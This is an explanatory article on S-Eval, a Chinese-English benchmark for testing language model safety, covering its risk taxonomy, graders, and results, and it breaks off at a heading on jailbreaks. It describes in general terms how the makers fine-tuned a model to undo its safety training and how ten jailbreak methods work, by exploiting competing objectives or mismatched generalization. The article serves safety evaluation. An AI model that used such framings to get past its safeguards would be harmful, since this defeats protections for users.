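# S-Eval: Alibaba and Zhejiang University's automated safety tests for language models

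## What is S-Eval, and which risks does it test for?

S-Eval is an automated test of whether a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gives harmful answers when a user tries to get them. Researchers at Zhejiang University and the Chinese technology company Alibaba released it in May 2024. One language model writes the test questions, in Chinese and English, and a second grades the answers (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *S-EVAL*). The questions cover a hierarchy of 102 risks, from tax evasion to terrorist attacks. The full set of 220,000 prompts consists of 20,000 plainly worded requests, half in each language, and 200,000 disguised versions of them.

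The paper lists its Alibaba authors only under Alibaba Group. In October 2025, the company published Octopus, a grading model for S-Eval, from an online account called Alibaba-AAIG, where AAIG is spelled out as Alibaba Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory. Alibaba announced this laboratory on 13 July 2021, and Synced's *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory* (2021) reported that it had 120 researchers. The release page, Alibaba AAIG's *Octopus*, credits the work jointly to Alibaba Security and to IS2Lab at Zhejiang University. AAIG may well be a unit of Alibaba Security, which would explain the credit, but neither of AAIG's pages states the relationship.

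The university partner is the Intelligent System Security Lab (IS2 Lab), part of Zhejiang University's College of Control Science and Engineering. Its head, Jingyi Wang, co-authored S-Eval, and the lab lists Alibaba among its industrial partners. Alibaba also makes Qwen, a family of language models that S-Eval tests alongside competing models.

The paper has several versions. An early one reports tests on 20 models, and the fourth, from April 2025, reports tests on 21. ISSTA, a software testing conference, accepted the paper in 2025, and a 2026 journal extension covers 29 models and adds a defence method. The prompts also came out in stages, with the first 2,000 base prompts on 23 May 2024 and the complete set on 25 October, according to the project page, IS2 Lab's *S-Eval* (2024).

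### How S-Eval measures safety

S-Eval is a benchmark, a common set of test prompts for comparing the safety of different language models. Developers train a language model on a vast body of text, some of it harmful, and then put it through safety training, which teaches it to decline dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of wording such a request so that the model answers anyway, for example by writing it in a cipher or burying it in an innocent-looking writing task. S-Eval's base risk prompts ask for something harmful in plain words. Its attack prompts reword those requests using ten known jailbreak methods, so each base risk prompt has ten attack prompts, one for each method.

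Models answer in free text, and there were hundreds of thousands of answers to judge, so Yuan and colleagues used another language model to decide whether each one was harmful. They fine-tuned Qwen-14B-Chat to make both the testing model, which writes prompts, and the critique model, which grades answers. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task.

For each prompt p and answer r, the critique model gives a verdict J(p, r), which is 1 if the answer is safe and 0 if it is harmful. Two measures follow:

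Safety score = (sum of J(p, r) over all base risk prompts) ÷ (number of base risk prompts)

Attack success rate = (sum of 1 − J(p, r) over all attack prompts) ÷ (number of attack prompts)

A model that answers 700 of 1,000 base risk prompts safely has a safety score of 70%. If it gives harmful answers to 4,000 of the 10,000 matching attack prompts, its attack success rate is 40%. A safer model has a higher safety score and a lower attack success rate. In this example, the jailbreaks raise the share of harmful answers from 30% (100% minus the safety score) to 40%.

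Both formulas give every prompt equal weight, however serious the harm, so a recipe for a chemical weapon counts against a model as much as advice on dodging tax. Because every prompt is meant to draw out a harmful response, a model that refused everything would get a perfect result on both. Neither formula measures how useful a model is or how often it refuses harmless questions.

### The case against earlier benchmarks

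S-Eval argues that another safety benchmark was needed because the many that existed by 2024 had three faults. Their lists of risks were coarse and differed between benchmarks, so a developer could learn that a model did badly but not on which risks. Their prompts were also too mild. Some benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, which don't resemble how people use chatbots, and others covered only a few outdated jailbreaks. Finally, people had to write and select the prompts and often judge the answers, which was too slow to keep up with new models and attacks.

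Results on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful questions that researchers often use to study jailbreaks, give some direct evidence of the second fault. Most of the models that Yuan and colleagues tested scored 95% or more, so AdvBench does little to separate one model from another.

The S-Eval paper compares its benchmark with AdvBench, HH-RLHF, Flames and SafetyPrompts. HH-RLHF, from the American company Anthropic, has 38,961 prompts by human writers who were trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Flames has 2,251 adversarial Chinese prompts designed by hand. SafetyPrompts is the closest to S-Eval in scale, with 100,000 Chinese prompts that its makers produced by having a general-purpose language model expand a smaller collection, but it sorts them into only 8 safety scenarios and 6 types of attack. S-Eval has 220,000 prompts covering 102 risks, and it automates the whole process from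 writing the prompts to grading the answers.

S-Eval's advantage in size is smaller than it looks, because it includes ten rewrites of each underlying request. It has 20,000 underlying requests, about half as many as HH-RLHF. The English and Chinese sets have identical counts in every category, and in the sample used in the experiments each English prompt matches a Chinese one, which suggests that there are closer to 10,000 distinct requests. That is still a lot for an automated system to produce. The rewrites are a fair way to test resistance to jailbreaks, but they don't widen the range of harms tested.

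The head-to-head comparison also leaves out six other benchmarks that Yuan and colleagues discuss in their survey of related work. One of them, Do-Not-Answer, has only 939 prompts but arranges them in a three-level taxonomy of risks. Another, SALAD-Bench, has 30,000 prompts, including versions strengthened with attacks. These two come closest to what Yuan and colleagues say earlier work lacked, and including them in the table would make the first fault in particular look less general.

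For safety reasons, IS2 Lab built the public release of S-Eval by "mixing only a few high-risk prompts with certain low-risk prompts". A developer who downloads it presumably gets a milder test than the testing model could produce.

### The eight dimensions

To build the taxonomy, Yuan and colleagues started with concerns that governments and companies already shared. They cite two policies, the European Union's AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards agency. They also cite Google's list of prohibited uses for generative AI and OpenAI's guide to its moderation service. Neither policy is Chinese, which is a little surprising for a benchmark that is half in Chinese and comes from a Chinese company. The researchers then used sociology and criminology to split the shared concerns into finer ones, citing works such as Ulrich Beck's *Risk Society* and a 1982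 RAND Corporation report on varieties of criminal behaviour. They also went through the taxonomies of earlier benchmarks and added risks they thought these had missed, such as threats from technology that acts autonomously.

The top level of the tree has eight risk dimensions. Crimes and Illegal Activities has the most prompts and covers drugs, weapons, pornography, property crime and economic crime, including breaches of administrative rules that are not crimes. Extremism covers violence or division in the service of an ideological, religious or political cause, and the authors consider it more dangerous than ordinary crime. Cybersecurity covers malicious code, break-ins and attacks on physical network equipment.

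Hate Speech is broader here than in ordinary use. It covers insults, bullying, defamation and threats against any person or group, while discrimination by race, sex or religion falls under Ethics and Morality. Ethics and Morality also covers science ethics, which includes biotechnology, psychological manipulation, lethal weapons that use AI and the destruction of humanity. Physical and Mental Health ranges from brawling and self-harm to depression. Data Privacy covers attempts to get a model to reveal private information about people or companies from its training data. The eighth dimension, Inappropriate Suggestions, covers biased, wrong or reckless advice on money, medicine and law.

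Each dimension has up to three levels below it. Ethics and Morality, for instance, divides into science ethics and social ethics, and social ethics divides into behavioural norms, resource allocation, and bias and discrimination. Of these three, only bias and discrimination divides further, into eight kinds: discrimination by occupation, race, gender, religion, region, sexual orientation and appearance, and discrimination against "special groups". A prompt about contempt for people from a certain province would belong under regional discrimination, at the fourth level, counting the dimension as the first.

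### What the number 102 counts

The 102 risks are the end points of the tree's branches, which stop at different levels. In the paper's full listing, 51 end points are at the fourth level, 42 at the third and 9 at the second. (The text gives 56 entries at the third level and 52 at the fourth, while the listing has 57 and 51. The sum is the same, so one entry has probably moved.) The table below shows the number of end points and base risk prompts in each dimension, using IS2 Lab's figures for the full set.

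| Risk dimension | End points | Base risk prompts per language | Average per end point | Prompts in the 1,000-prompt sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes and Illegal Activities | 20 | 2,348 | 117 | 180 |
| Data Privacy | 36 | 1,342 | 37 | 100 |
| Hate Speech | 4 | 1,193 | 298 | 140 |
| Extremism | 6 | 1,097 | 183 | 120 |
| Inappropriate Suggestions | 3 | 1,016 | 339 | 120 |
| Physical and Mental Health | 7 | 1,002 | 143 | 100 |
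| Cybersecurity | 12 | 1,002 | 84 | 140 |
| Ethics and Morality | 14 | 1,000 | 71 | 100 |
| Total | 102 | 10,000 | 98 | 1,000 |

More than a third of S-Eval's 102 risks are kinds of private data. Driver's licence numbers, passport numbers and a company's after-sales strategy are each a separate risk, while all of medicine is a single risk. If every branch of the tree stopped at the third level, it would have 66 end points, 11 of them about privacy, and at the second level it would have 25. The total of 102 therefore mostly reflects how finely S-Eval divides its categories, and it divides privacy much more finely than anything else.

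This distorts the overall scores less than one might fear, because each category's weight depends on its number of prompts, not its number of end points. The S-Eval experiments used 1,000 base risk prompts per language, balanced over the top two levels of the tree. The last column of the table is inferred from the published results. For example, every score for Crimes and Illegal Activities corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 180. Data Privacy makes up a tenth of the sample.

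A subset of a hundred prompts is too small to provide the fine detail that S-Eval promises. Spread over 36 end points, it has fewer than three prompts for each, too few to show whether a model guards medical records better than phone numbers. The paper's own table of scores goes no finer than the eight dimensions. Even the full set has only about 37 prompts for each kind of private data. If a model's true safety score were 70%, chance alone could move its result on 37 prompts by about 15 percentage points either way.

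Yuan and colleagues say that the taxonomy aims to cover all the necessary dimensions of safety evaluation. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) says the 102 risks cover "a much broader safety space than manually curated datasets". The eight dimensions are broad, but the number of risks is a poor measure of breadth, and the list has gaps. It has no entry for political disinformation, false news, human trafficking or gambling, and it includes chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones. Some prompts on these subjects may appear under related headings, but a developer who wanted a score for any of them would have to add the risk first, which the framework allows.

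S-Eval also describes its risks as "decoupled" from one another by intent and context. Intent does settle some cases. One of the paper's worked examples, a question about using electronic devices to interfere with security systems in order to steal, touches on both cybersecurity and theft, but its purpose places it under theft. Other categories still overlap. Fraud is an end point under property crime, and financial fraud is another under economic crime. Worms, viruses and Trojans each have an entry beside "malware", which includes all three. A second worked example asks how to threaten people by economic means, and it would fit extortion about as well as threats and intimidation. These overlaps don't affect the overall safety score, because each prompt counts once wherever it is placed. They do affect comparisons between dimensions, since a borderline prompt counts toward the score of whichever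 dimension it is placed in.

Inappropriate Suggestions differs from most of S-Eval's risk categories, where the user wants something harmful, the model can supply it, and the safe response is to decline. Someone who asks about a drug dose or a tenancy dispute usually means no harm, but may be hurt if the answer is outdated or made up. Improving the model's medical knowledge would help prevent wrong medical answers, but more safety training against criminals would do little. Grading is also harder, because spotting a wrong dose requires knowing the right one, while recognizing instructions for picking a lock takes little expertise. S-Eval combines both kinds of failure in a single safety score, with Inappropriate Suggestions making up 12% of the sample, so two models with the same score may need quite different fixes.

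## How does S-Eval write its tests and grade the answers?

A developer who needs thousands of harmful prompts can't rely on a commercial chatbot to write them, because safety training teaches such models to refuse. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4 for prompts about crime, it refused 80% of the time. General-purpose models that do comply tend to write prompts too mild to be much use. The researchers therefore built their own testing model through "unalignment", meaning fine-tuning that deliberately undoes a model's safety training. They chose Qwen-14B-Chat because it was strong in both Chinese and English for its size, and trained it on pairs of instructions and harmful prompts.

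### From a risk to a prompt

The simplest way to produce a prompt is to start from a written definition of a risk. For each definition, specialists with years of experience in content review wrote a small number of good prompts or rewrote ones they found online, and the testing model learned from these examples to write prompts from definitions. If a developer added a definition of gambling, which the taxonomy lacks, the testing model should be able to write prompts about it without further training, and a few sample prompts in the instruction would help.

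Prompts written from a definition alone can be generic, so Yuan and colleagues collected web material on each risk and organised it into keywords, documents and knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts). With this material in the instruction, the testing model can, for example, write prompts about the details of a particular fraud rather than fraud in general.

The testing model can also make an existing prompt less blunt by replacing the words that signal danger with vaguer ones and adding a respectable-sounding background. This is meant to make prompts useful again when newer models have learned to refuse them. As a result, some of S-Eval's base risk prompts are less plainly worded than the name suggests, and they aren't clearly distinct from attack prompts. Heavy softening also makes grading harder, because a helpful answer isn't clearly a failure if an innocent person might well ask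 the same question.

To measure how much the fine-tuning helped, the researchers asked GPT-4, the original Qwen-14B-Chat and the testing model for 1,000 prompts each on Crimes and Illegal Activities. All the prompts went through the same selection process. Five other models then answered the ones that passed, so a lower safety score in the last column means the prompts drew more harmful answers.

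| Prompt writer | Requests refused | Usable prompts | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.0% | 12.3% | 75.12% |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 0.0% | 19.0% | 71.89% |
| Testing model | 0.0% | 82.8% | 63.10% |

GPT-4's main problem was refusal. About 60% of the prompts it agreed to write were usable (123 of roughly 200). Qwen-14B-Chat never refused, but 81% of its prompts were too similar to others or too harmless to keep. Fewer refusals therefore can't explain the testing model's advantage over Qwen-14B-Chat, which probably comes from the examples of good prompts that people supplied. The experiment covers only one of the eight dimensions, and the result may not apply to areas like medical advice, where a good test prompt is a question that models get wrong.

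### Ten attacks in two families

The testing model writes ten attack prompts for each selected base risk prompt. To train it, Yuan and colleagues applied ten known jailbreak methods to prompts they had already collected, then used the pairs of original and altered prompts as training data. This let one model replace ten separate tools, some of which needed manual effort.

The ten methods belong to two families, which the researchers took from earlier work on why safety training fails. One family exploits competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to be helpful and follow instructions as well as to be harmless. These attacks test how reliably the chatbot stays harmless when these goals conflict, by framing a request so that refusing it would mean disobeying an instruction or leaving a task unfinished.

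The other family of attacks exploits mismatched generalization. A model learns many skills from its training text, such as reading ciphers and program code, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. The model may therefore answer a harmful request in an unusual format that it would refuse in ordinary language.

The testing model sometimes gets stuck repeating itself and produces a meaningless attack prompt. Other language models check for these failures, and people review the cases those models can't classify. The testing model then writes replacements for the failed prompts.

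### Which prompts survive

Base risk prompts go through two filters. The first removes near-duplicates by giving each pair of prompts a similarity score:

S = 0.2 × (semantic similarity) + 0.8 × (edit similarity)

For semantic similarity, an embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the formula compares the two lists. Edit similarity is based on Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. If S is above 0.55, the researchers keep only the longer prompt.

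With these weights, spelling matters far more than meaning. "How can I avoid paying income tax?" and "Which tricks hide my earnings from the revenue office?" ask for nearly the same thing. If their semantic similarity is 0.9 and their edit similarity is 0.3, then S = 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, and S-Eval keeps both. It even keeps two questions with identical meanings if their edit similarity is below about 0.44. S-Eval can also wrongly remove a question whose meaning is different. "How can I forge a birth certificate?" and "How can I forge a death certificate?" differ by 3 characters out of 36, which gives an edit similarity of 0.92. That alone adds 0.73 to S, which is enough for S-Eval to remove one of them.

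There is a reasonable case for favouring spelling, because prompts about the same risk have similar meanings and a filter that relied mainly on meaning might remove most of them. But the full set probably contains many paraphrases, so its 10,000 prompts per language provide less independent evidence than 10,000 prompts with different meanings would.

The second filter removes harmless prompts. Several models answer each prompt, and a judge model gives every answer a safety confidence between 0 and 1. If the average is 0.95 or more, the researchers drop the prompt. A single doubtful answer can be enough to keep a prompt. With five models, for example, four answers at 0.99 and one at 0.75 average 0.942. As models become safer, developers can change the cut-off or use safer models in the filter.

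Yuan and colleagues use the same kind of judge to filter the prompts and to score the tested models, which makes S-Eval look somewhat harder than it is. For example, if the judge wrongly marks correct answers about a certain medicine as unsafe, prompts about that medicine will pass the filter and then lower every model's safety score because of the same error. If the judge misses a type of harm, the filter will tend to drop prompts that elicit that harm. This also lowers the models' scores, because the judge would have counted their answers to those prompts as safe.

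The experiment with the three prompt writers puts a rough limit on this effect, at least for crime. Selection removed 17.2% of the testing model's prompts, including duplicates, and the five models' average safety score on the rest was 63%. Even if they would have answered every removed prompt safely, their score without selection would have been about 69%. Selection therefore lowered the score by at most about six points, and the judge's mistakes account for only part of that. The filter does bias comparisons with benchmarks such as AdvBench, whose prompts didn't go through it.

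### The critique model

To train the critique model, the researchers put 10,000 queries to ten models, which produced 100,000 question-and-answer pairs. GPT-4 labelled the pairs, specialists corrected the labels, and the researchers fine-tuned another copy of Qwen-14B-Chat on the corrected pairs.

They then tested it on 1,000 Chinese and 1,000 English answers that people had labelled, and compared it with simple text-matching rules, GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's safety classifier LLaMA-Guard-2. In the table below, recall is the share of unsafe answers that a grader catches, and precision is the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Balanced accuracy is the average of the grader's accuracy rates on unsafe and safe answers. All figures are percentages.

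| Grader | Recall, Chinese | Recall, English | Precision, Chinese | Precision, English | Balanced accuracy, Chinese | Balanced accuracy, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique model | 88.98 | 84.13 | 92.37 | 90.97 | 92.23 | 88.23 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 58.27 | 47.60 | 94.07 | 93.83 | 78.00 | 72.36 |
| LLaMA-Guard-2 | 54.07 | 41.13 | 95.37 | 93.81 | 76.23 | 69.32 |
| Rule matching | 61.15 | 62.84 | 74.44 | 72.01 | 74.12 | 70.19 |

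(The project page from Yuan and colleagues gives LLaMA-Guard-2 a Chinese recall of 57.07%, but only 54.07% is consistent with its other two Chinese figures.)

The percentages are precise enough to recover the underlying counts. In English, 479 of the 1,000 answers were unsafe. The critique model caught 403 of them and wrongly flagged 40 of the 521 safe answers. GPT-4-Turbo caught only 228 but wrongly flagged just 15 safe answers. GPT-4-Turbo and LLaMA-Guard-2 are usually right when they flag an answer, but they miss about half of the unsafe ones.

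Some of that gap may reflect different definitions of harm. The critique model was trained on labels made for S-Eval, while LLaMA-Guard-2 ran with its default settings and GPT-4-Turbo with a set-up from another benchmark. The result shows that the critique model is best at applying S-Eval's standard, which is its job in S-Eval, but not that it is the best judge of harm in general. GPT-4-Turbo's poor recall also suggests that the specialists' corrections mattered a great deal, because a closely related model drafted the training labels.

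Asking the critique model to reason step by step before giving its verdict made little difference, perhaps because its training included no such reasoning. Balanced accuracy rose to 92.83% in Chinese and fell to 86.78% in English.

Yuan and colleagues offer two further checks for bias. In the first, at least three of the four graders agreed on 88.5% of the Chinese answers and 83.7% of the English ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at least three of four graders would agree 62.5% of the time if they tossed coins. The second, more useful check compares the critique model's safety scores with LLaMA-Guard-2's on English answers from 12 models. The scores had a correlation of 0.92, so the two graders broadly agree on which models are safer, though they can still disagree widely on how safe each model is.

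All 2,000 answers used in the validation came from one model, Qwen-7B-Chat, and this is its biggest weakness. Qwen-7B-Chat is a smaller relative of the model the critique model is built on, but S-Eval uses the critique model to grade products from many other companies. The critique model may do worse on answers that are longer or more evasive than those it was tested on. The published error rates also don't separate answers to plain requests from answers to jailbreaks, where the harmful part may be inside a story or a block of code.

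### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If a grader's error rates are known, a simple calculation can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in steps that are easy to follow with S-Eval's English figures.

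The critique model catches 84.13% of unsafe answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of that figure and the success rate on safe answers, so the latter must be 2 × 88.23 − 84.13 = 92.33%. The other 7.67% of safe answers are false alarms. If t is the true share of unsafe answers and p is the share that the critique model reports, then:

p = 0.8413t + 0.0767(1 − t)

t = (p − 0.0767) ÷ 0.7646

An observed unsafe rate of 40% therefore suggests a true rate of about 42%, while an observed 12.4%, the lowest English rate in S-Eval's main results, suggests about 6%. The critique model overestimates the unsafe rate when fewer than a third of a model's answers are unsafe, and underestimates it above that point. It also shrinks the differences between models, so a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as about 7.6.

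The corrected numbers are quite uncertain. With 1,000 test prompts and 1,000 hand-labelled answers, the estimate is 6%, but because of chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. The calculation also assumes the critique model makes mistakes at the same rate on every model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between models can be systematically wrong when this assumption fails, and that the error gets much worse with a weak grader.

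The critique model is a fairly strong grader, but the assumption still matters for the safest models. Suppose it wrongly flagged 12% of one model's safe answers, perhaps because that model discusses the danger at length before declining. An observed rate of 12.4% would then mean a true rate of about 0.6%. If it wrongly flagged only 4%, the true rate would be about 10.5%. Hand-labelling a few hundred answers from each tested model would narrow this range considerably, and would take little work compared with running the more than 500,000 queries in the experiments.

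### How much of the work is automatic?

Yuan and colleagues claim that the whole process "requires no human involvement", and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* repeats that S-Eval removes the need for human annotation. This is roughly true once the two models exist. A developer can then generate prompts, collect a new chatbot's answers and grade them with hardly any manual work, apart from checking some doubtful attack prompts.

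Building the system required human work. Specialists wrote or rewrote the first prompts, set the rules for softening them and produced examples by hand. They also corrected GPT-4's labels for the critique model, and people labelled the 2,000 test answers. Some of this work will have to be repeated. The testing model may be able to write prompts about a new risk from its definition, but someone still has to check that the critique model can recognise the harm. A new kind of jailbreak would need new training examples.

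Newer projects also still promote automation as an advantage. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) present SafetyFlow, a system of AI agents that builds safety benchmarks, and complain that existing benchmarks generally still depend on laborious manual curation.

### Octopus

The grader that anyone can download is Octopus, a newer model that Alibaba AAIG built by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on S-Eval prompts and answers in both languages. The first word of its output is the verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", and its safety score is the probability it assigns to "safe" as that word. Users can also ask for an explanation, but it comes after the verdict and can't have influenced it, so developers should treat it as a justification, not a record of how Octopus reached its decision.

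Users can set their own threshold for the safety score. If answers scoring below the threshold count as unsafe, a higher threshold will flag more of them, so AAIG's advice that a lower one catches more risks looks like a mistake.

AAIG compared Octopus with five other graders on S-Eval and three outside datasets. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100. The last column averages the outside datasets alone.

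| Grader | S-Eval | Aegis | WildGuard | BeaverTails | Outside average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule matching | 59.13 | 59.77 | 30.41 | 73.86 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 73.06 | 54.08 | 44.28 | 72.80 | 57.1 |
| LLaMA-Guard-2 | 60.11 | 67.21 | 78.10 | 71.80 | 72.4 |
| WildGuard | 41.17 | 83.40 | 82.78 | 84.14 | 83.4 |
| MD-Judge-v0.2 | 69.21 | 81.56 | 87.79 | 85.10 | 84.8 |
| Octopus | 90.34 | 81.10 | 84.81 | 82.45 | 82.8 |

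Octopus has the best average over all four datasets, 84.68, but its lead comes from S-Eval, the only one it trained on. On the other three, it scores between 81 and 85. MD-Judge-v0.2 beats it on all three, though it had an advantage on BeaverTails because it trained on part of that dataset. WildGuard, a grader that shares its name with one of the datasets, beats Octopus on two. Octopus still generalizes well for a model trained on a single benchmark, but AAIG cautions that its accuracy may fall on other datasets.

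Octopus has an F1 score of 90.34, and the original critique model's results work out at about 89 over both languages. These scores don't show that Octopus is an improvement, because the two tests evidently used different material: GPT-4-Turbo scores 73 in AAIG's comparison and about 67 on the earlier 2,000 answers. Octopus has already had some use in other research. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which describes a safety training method, includes a prompt template for it. Octopus is the obvious choice among these six for grading answers to S-Eval's own prompts, but a developer with a different set of prompts would do better to start with MD-Judge and check a sample by hand.

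## What did S-Eval find, and how far do the findings hold?

The main experiments tested 21 language models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores describe an earlier generation of chatbots. Seventeen of the models answered 1,000 base risk prompts in English and ten attack versions of each. Eleven of those 17 also took the matching Chinese test. The other four of the 21 appear only in a comparison of model sizes.

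The table gives the safety scores of eight models, including the highest and lowest in each language. Anyone can download an open model, while a closed one runs only on its developer's servers.

| Model | Developer | Access | Chinese (%) | English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ErnieBot-4.0 | Baidu | Closed | 79.7 | 87.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | Meta | Open | – | 85.1 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | Alibaba | Open | 73.1 | 71.5 |
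| GPT-4-Turbo | OpenAI | Closed | 57.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | 54.0 | 52.0 |
| Gemini-1.0-Pro | Google | Closed | 53.9 | 41.9 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 01.AI | Open | 46.7 | 39.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Mistral AI | Open | – | 34.2 |

Another draw of 1,000 prompts would give slightly different scores. Chance can move a score near 60% by about 3 percentage points either way, and a gap of less than about 4 points between two models may also be due to chance. GPT-4-Turbo's lead over GPT-4o is therefore convincing in English but not in Chinese. On a dimension with only 100 prompts, the margin of error is up to 10 points either way.

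Developers who want more precise results can use larger sets. In March 2025, Yuan and colleagues divided the benchmark into four sizes, with 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 base risk prompts per language. The largest would cut the margin of error on the overall score to about 1 point.

### Comparison with other benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues also ran the models on AdvBench, HH-RLHF, Flames and SafetyPrompts, using Google Translate to produce the missing language versions. They report that every model scored lower on S-Eval than on any of the other four, but their results contain one exception in 112 comparisons. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat scored 85.1% on S-Eval in English and 84.6% on Flames, a difference well within chance. S-Eval is clearly the hardest of the five, although it had the advantage of a filter that removes prompts most models answer safely.

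The models' scores also vary more on S-Eval than on the other benchmarks compared. Yuan and colleagues report a "95% confidence interval" of 30.6 points in Chinese and 50.4 in English, while the next widest, for Flames, is 19.5 and 22.4. The term is misleading because a confidence interval normally describes how precise an estimate is. These figures match the width of the range containing the middle 95% of the models' scores, so they show how much the models differ.

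A wide spread of scores makes it easier to tell two models apart, but S-Eval and Flames rank the models in a similar order. In English, the same six models take the top six places on both benchmarks. The largest difference is for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which ranks seventh of 17 on S-Eval and fourteenth on Flames. A developer who only wants a rough ranking would learn much the same from either benchmark.

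### Strong and weak areas

A single model's scores can vary widely between risk dimensions. Yi-34B-Chat scored 81% on Data Privacy in Chinese but 25% on Ethics and Morality. Mistral-7B scored 65% on Data Privacy in English and 9% on Extremism. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, and they are the best argument for reporting results by dimension.

Most of the models were less safe on Inappropriate Suggestions, the dimension for bad advice on money, medicine and law, than they were overall. Yuan and colleagues say this was true of all the models, but Yi-34B-Chat, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct did slightly better there than overall. In Chinese, the lowest average is for Ethics and Morality.

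GPT-4o's result on Inappropriate Suggestions raises doubt about what that score measures. GPT-4o scored 23% in Chinese, while the much smaller Qwen-1.8B-Chat scored 42%, even though GPT-4o surely knows more medicine and law. The critique model may be penalizing specific advice even when it is correct, which would favour a model that gives vague answers or declines.

The 11 models tested in both languages averaged 41% on Ethics and Morality in Chinese and 56% in English, although their overall averages were almost the same, at 60.7% and 60.9%. On matching ethics prompts, ErnieBot-4.0 scored 57% in Chinese and 89% in English. The models may be less careful about ethics in Chinese, or the critique model may apply a stricter standard to Chinese ethics answers. Hand-labelling a sample of the ethics answers in both languages would help distinguish between these explanations.

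### Are closed models safer?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that closed models are safer overall than open ones, but their scores don't support this. In Chinese, the closed models average 61.3% and the open ones 60.4%. In English, the open models lead by 62.0% to 60.4%.

ErnieBot-4.0 substantially raises the closed group's average. The other three closed models average 55.2% in Chinese and 51.3% in English, well below the open models. Yuan and colleagues suggest that ErnieBot does well because of an outer filter that checks content and blocks sensitive words. If so, its score measures the model and filter together, while the open models were scored on their own. A company could add a similar filter to an open model.

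The group averages also depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. With only four closed models, replacing one can change the result.

### Does safety fall at the largest size?

To see how safety varies with model size, Yuan and colleagues tested ten models from the Qwen, Vicuna and LLaMA-2 families on the English base risk prompts. Size here means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In all three families, the safety score rose with size and then fell at the largest model. The researchers infer that each family has a size beyond which more parameters may not improve safety and may even reduce it.

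The fall is clear for LLaMA-2, from 85.1% at 13 billion parameters to 77.2% at 70 billion. Qwen's fall, from 73.5% at 14 billion to 71.5% at 72 billion, could easily be chance. Qwen's Chinese scores, which this comparison leaves out, rise with size, from 60.5% at 1.8 billion parameters to 66.5% at 14 billion and 73.1% at 72 billion. LLaMA-3, also left out, supports the researchers' view. Its score drops from 69.1% at 8 billion parameters to 54.7% at 70 billion.

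The largest model was less safe in two generations of Meta's models, but the Qwen results show no general rule. Three or four sizes per family are also too few to locate a threshold, and developers may not give every size the same safety training. The results do support the more modest conclusion that a bigger model isn't reliably safer, since Qwen-1.8B-Chat scored as safer than Yi-34B-Chat in both languages.

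The LLaMA-3 models also scored lower than the LLaMA-2 models, and GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-4-Turbo. Yuan and colleagues link this to newer models refusing less often. S-Eval can't show whether refusing less made them worse overall, since it doesn't test for needless refusals.

### Does randomness make models less safe?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a developer can control how random each choice is. With greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token. A higher temperature makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often. Top-k limits the choice to the k most likely tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

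Yuan and colleagues varied these settings one at a time for the Qwen and LLaMA-2 families. Safety scores fell steadily as temperature and top-p rose. Raising top-k lowered the scores at first, then made little difference. The researchers conclude that randomness makes models less safe.

The experiment can't establish this, because it used only prompts that the models had answered safely under greedy decoding. Every model started at 100%, so its score could only stay the same or fall. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 prompts safely under greedy decoding, and randomness then turns 35 of those answers harmful and 35 of the 300 harmful ones safe. The model's safety score over all 1,000 prompts is still 70%, but testing only the 700 would show a fall from 100% to 95%.

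The result does show that some prompts that get a safe answer once may not get one every time. With randomness switched on, a user who gets a refusal can ask again, and a later answer may be harmful. A test that collects only one answer per prompt will miss this.

### Other languages

Yuan and colleagues used Google Translate to put the base risk prompts into French and Korean, tested ten models on them, and translated the answers into English for grading. Some open models did far worse in French or Korean than in their stronger languages. Baichuan2-13B-Chat, from the Chinese company Baichuan, fell from 77.4% in English to 33.9% in Korean. ChatGLM3-6B, another Chinese model, fell from 59.7% in Chinese to 29.2% in French. The three closed models in this test were much more consistent across languages.

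ChatGLM3-6B had the highest safety score in Korean, but only because it often produced irrelevant or repetitive text. The critique model rated this text as safe because it contained no harmful instructions. A high safety score may therefore be weak evidence of a model's safety training if the model can barely generate coherent text in that language.

The researchers conclude that models become less safe in languages with less training text available. To test this further, they added Bengali and Swahili for GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. The two models' average scores were:

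| Language | Average safety score (%) |
|---|---|
| English | 56.0 |
| Chinese | 55.9 |
| Korean | 54.6 |
| Bengali | 53.0 |
| French | 51.5 |
| Swahili | 46.2 |

Swahili fits the claim, but French doesn't, because it has far more text available than Korean or Bengali and still ranks below both. Translation may also have introduced errors in the prompts and answers. The evidence supports testing a model in every language it will serve, but the amount of training text in a language is a poor guide to how the model will do in it.

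### Jailbreaks

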